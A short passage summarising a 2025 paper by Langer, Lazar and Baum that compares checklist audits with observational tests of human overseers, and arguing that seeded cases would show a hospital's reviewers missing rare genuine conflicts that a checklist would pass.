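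*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether staff have had training and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could observe the overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap but may not show that oversight works. Tests provide evidence of whether it works, but they require expertise, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. Some risks, such as unfairness, also lack an agreed right answer to test against. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

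Seeded cases would give the hospital the second kind of evidence with little extra work, since it needs them anyway to raise prevalence. Langer and colleagues suggest that auditors might start with a checklist and turn to tests if the results are unclear. That order could fail for rare conflicts, because a hospital could complete every item on the checklist while its reviewers missed half of the genuine cases, and the auditor would see no reason in its ordinary records to look further.
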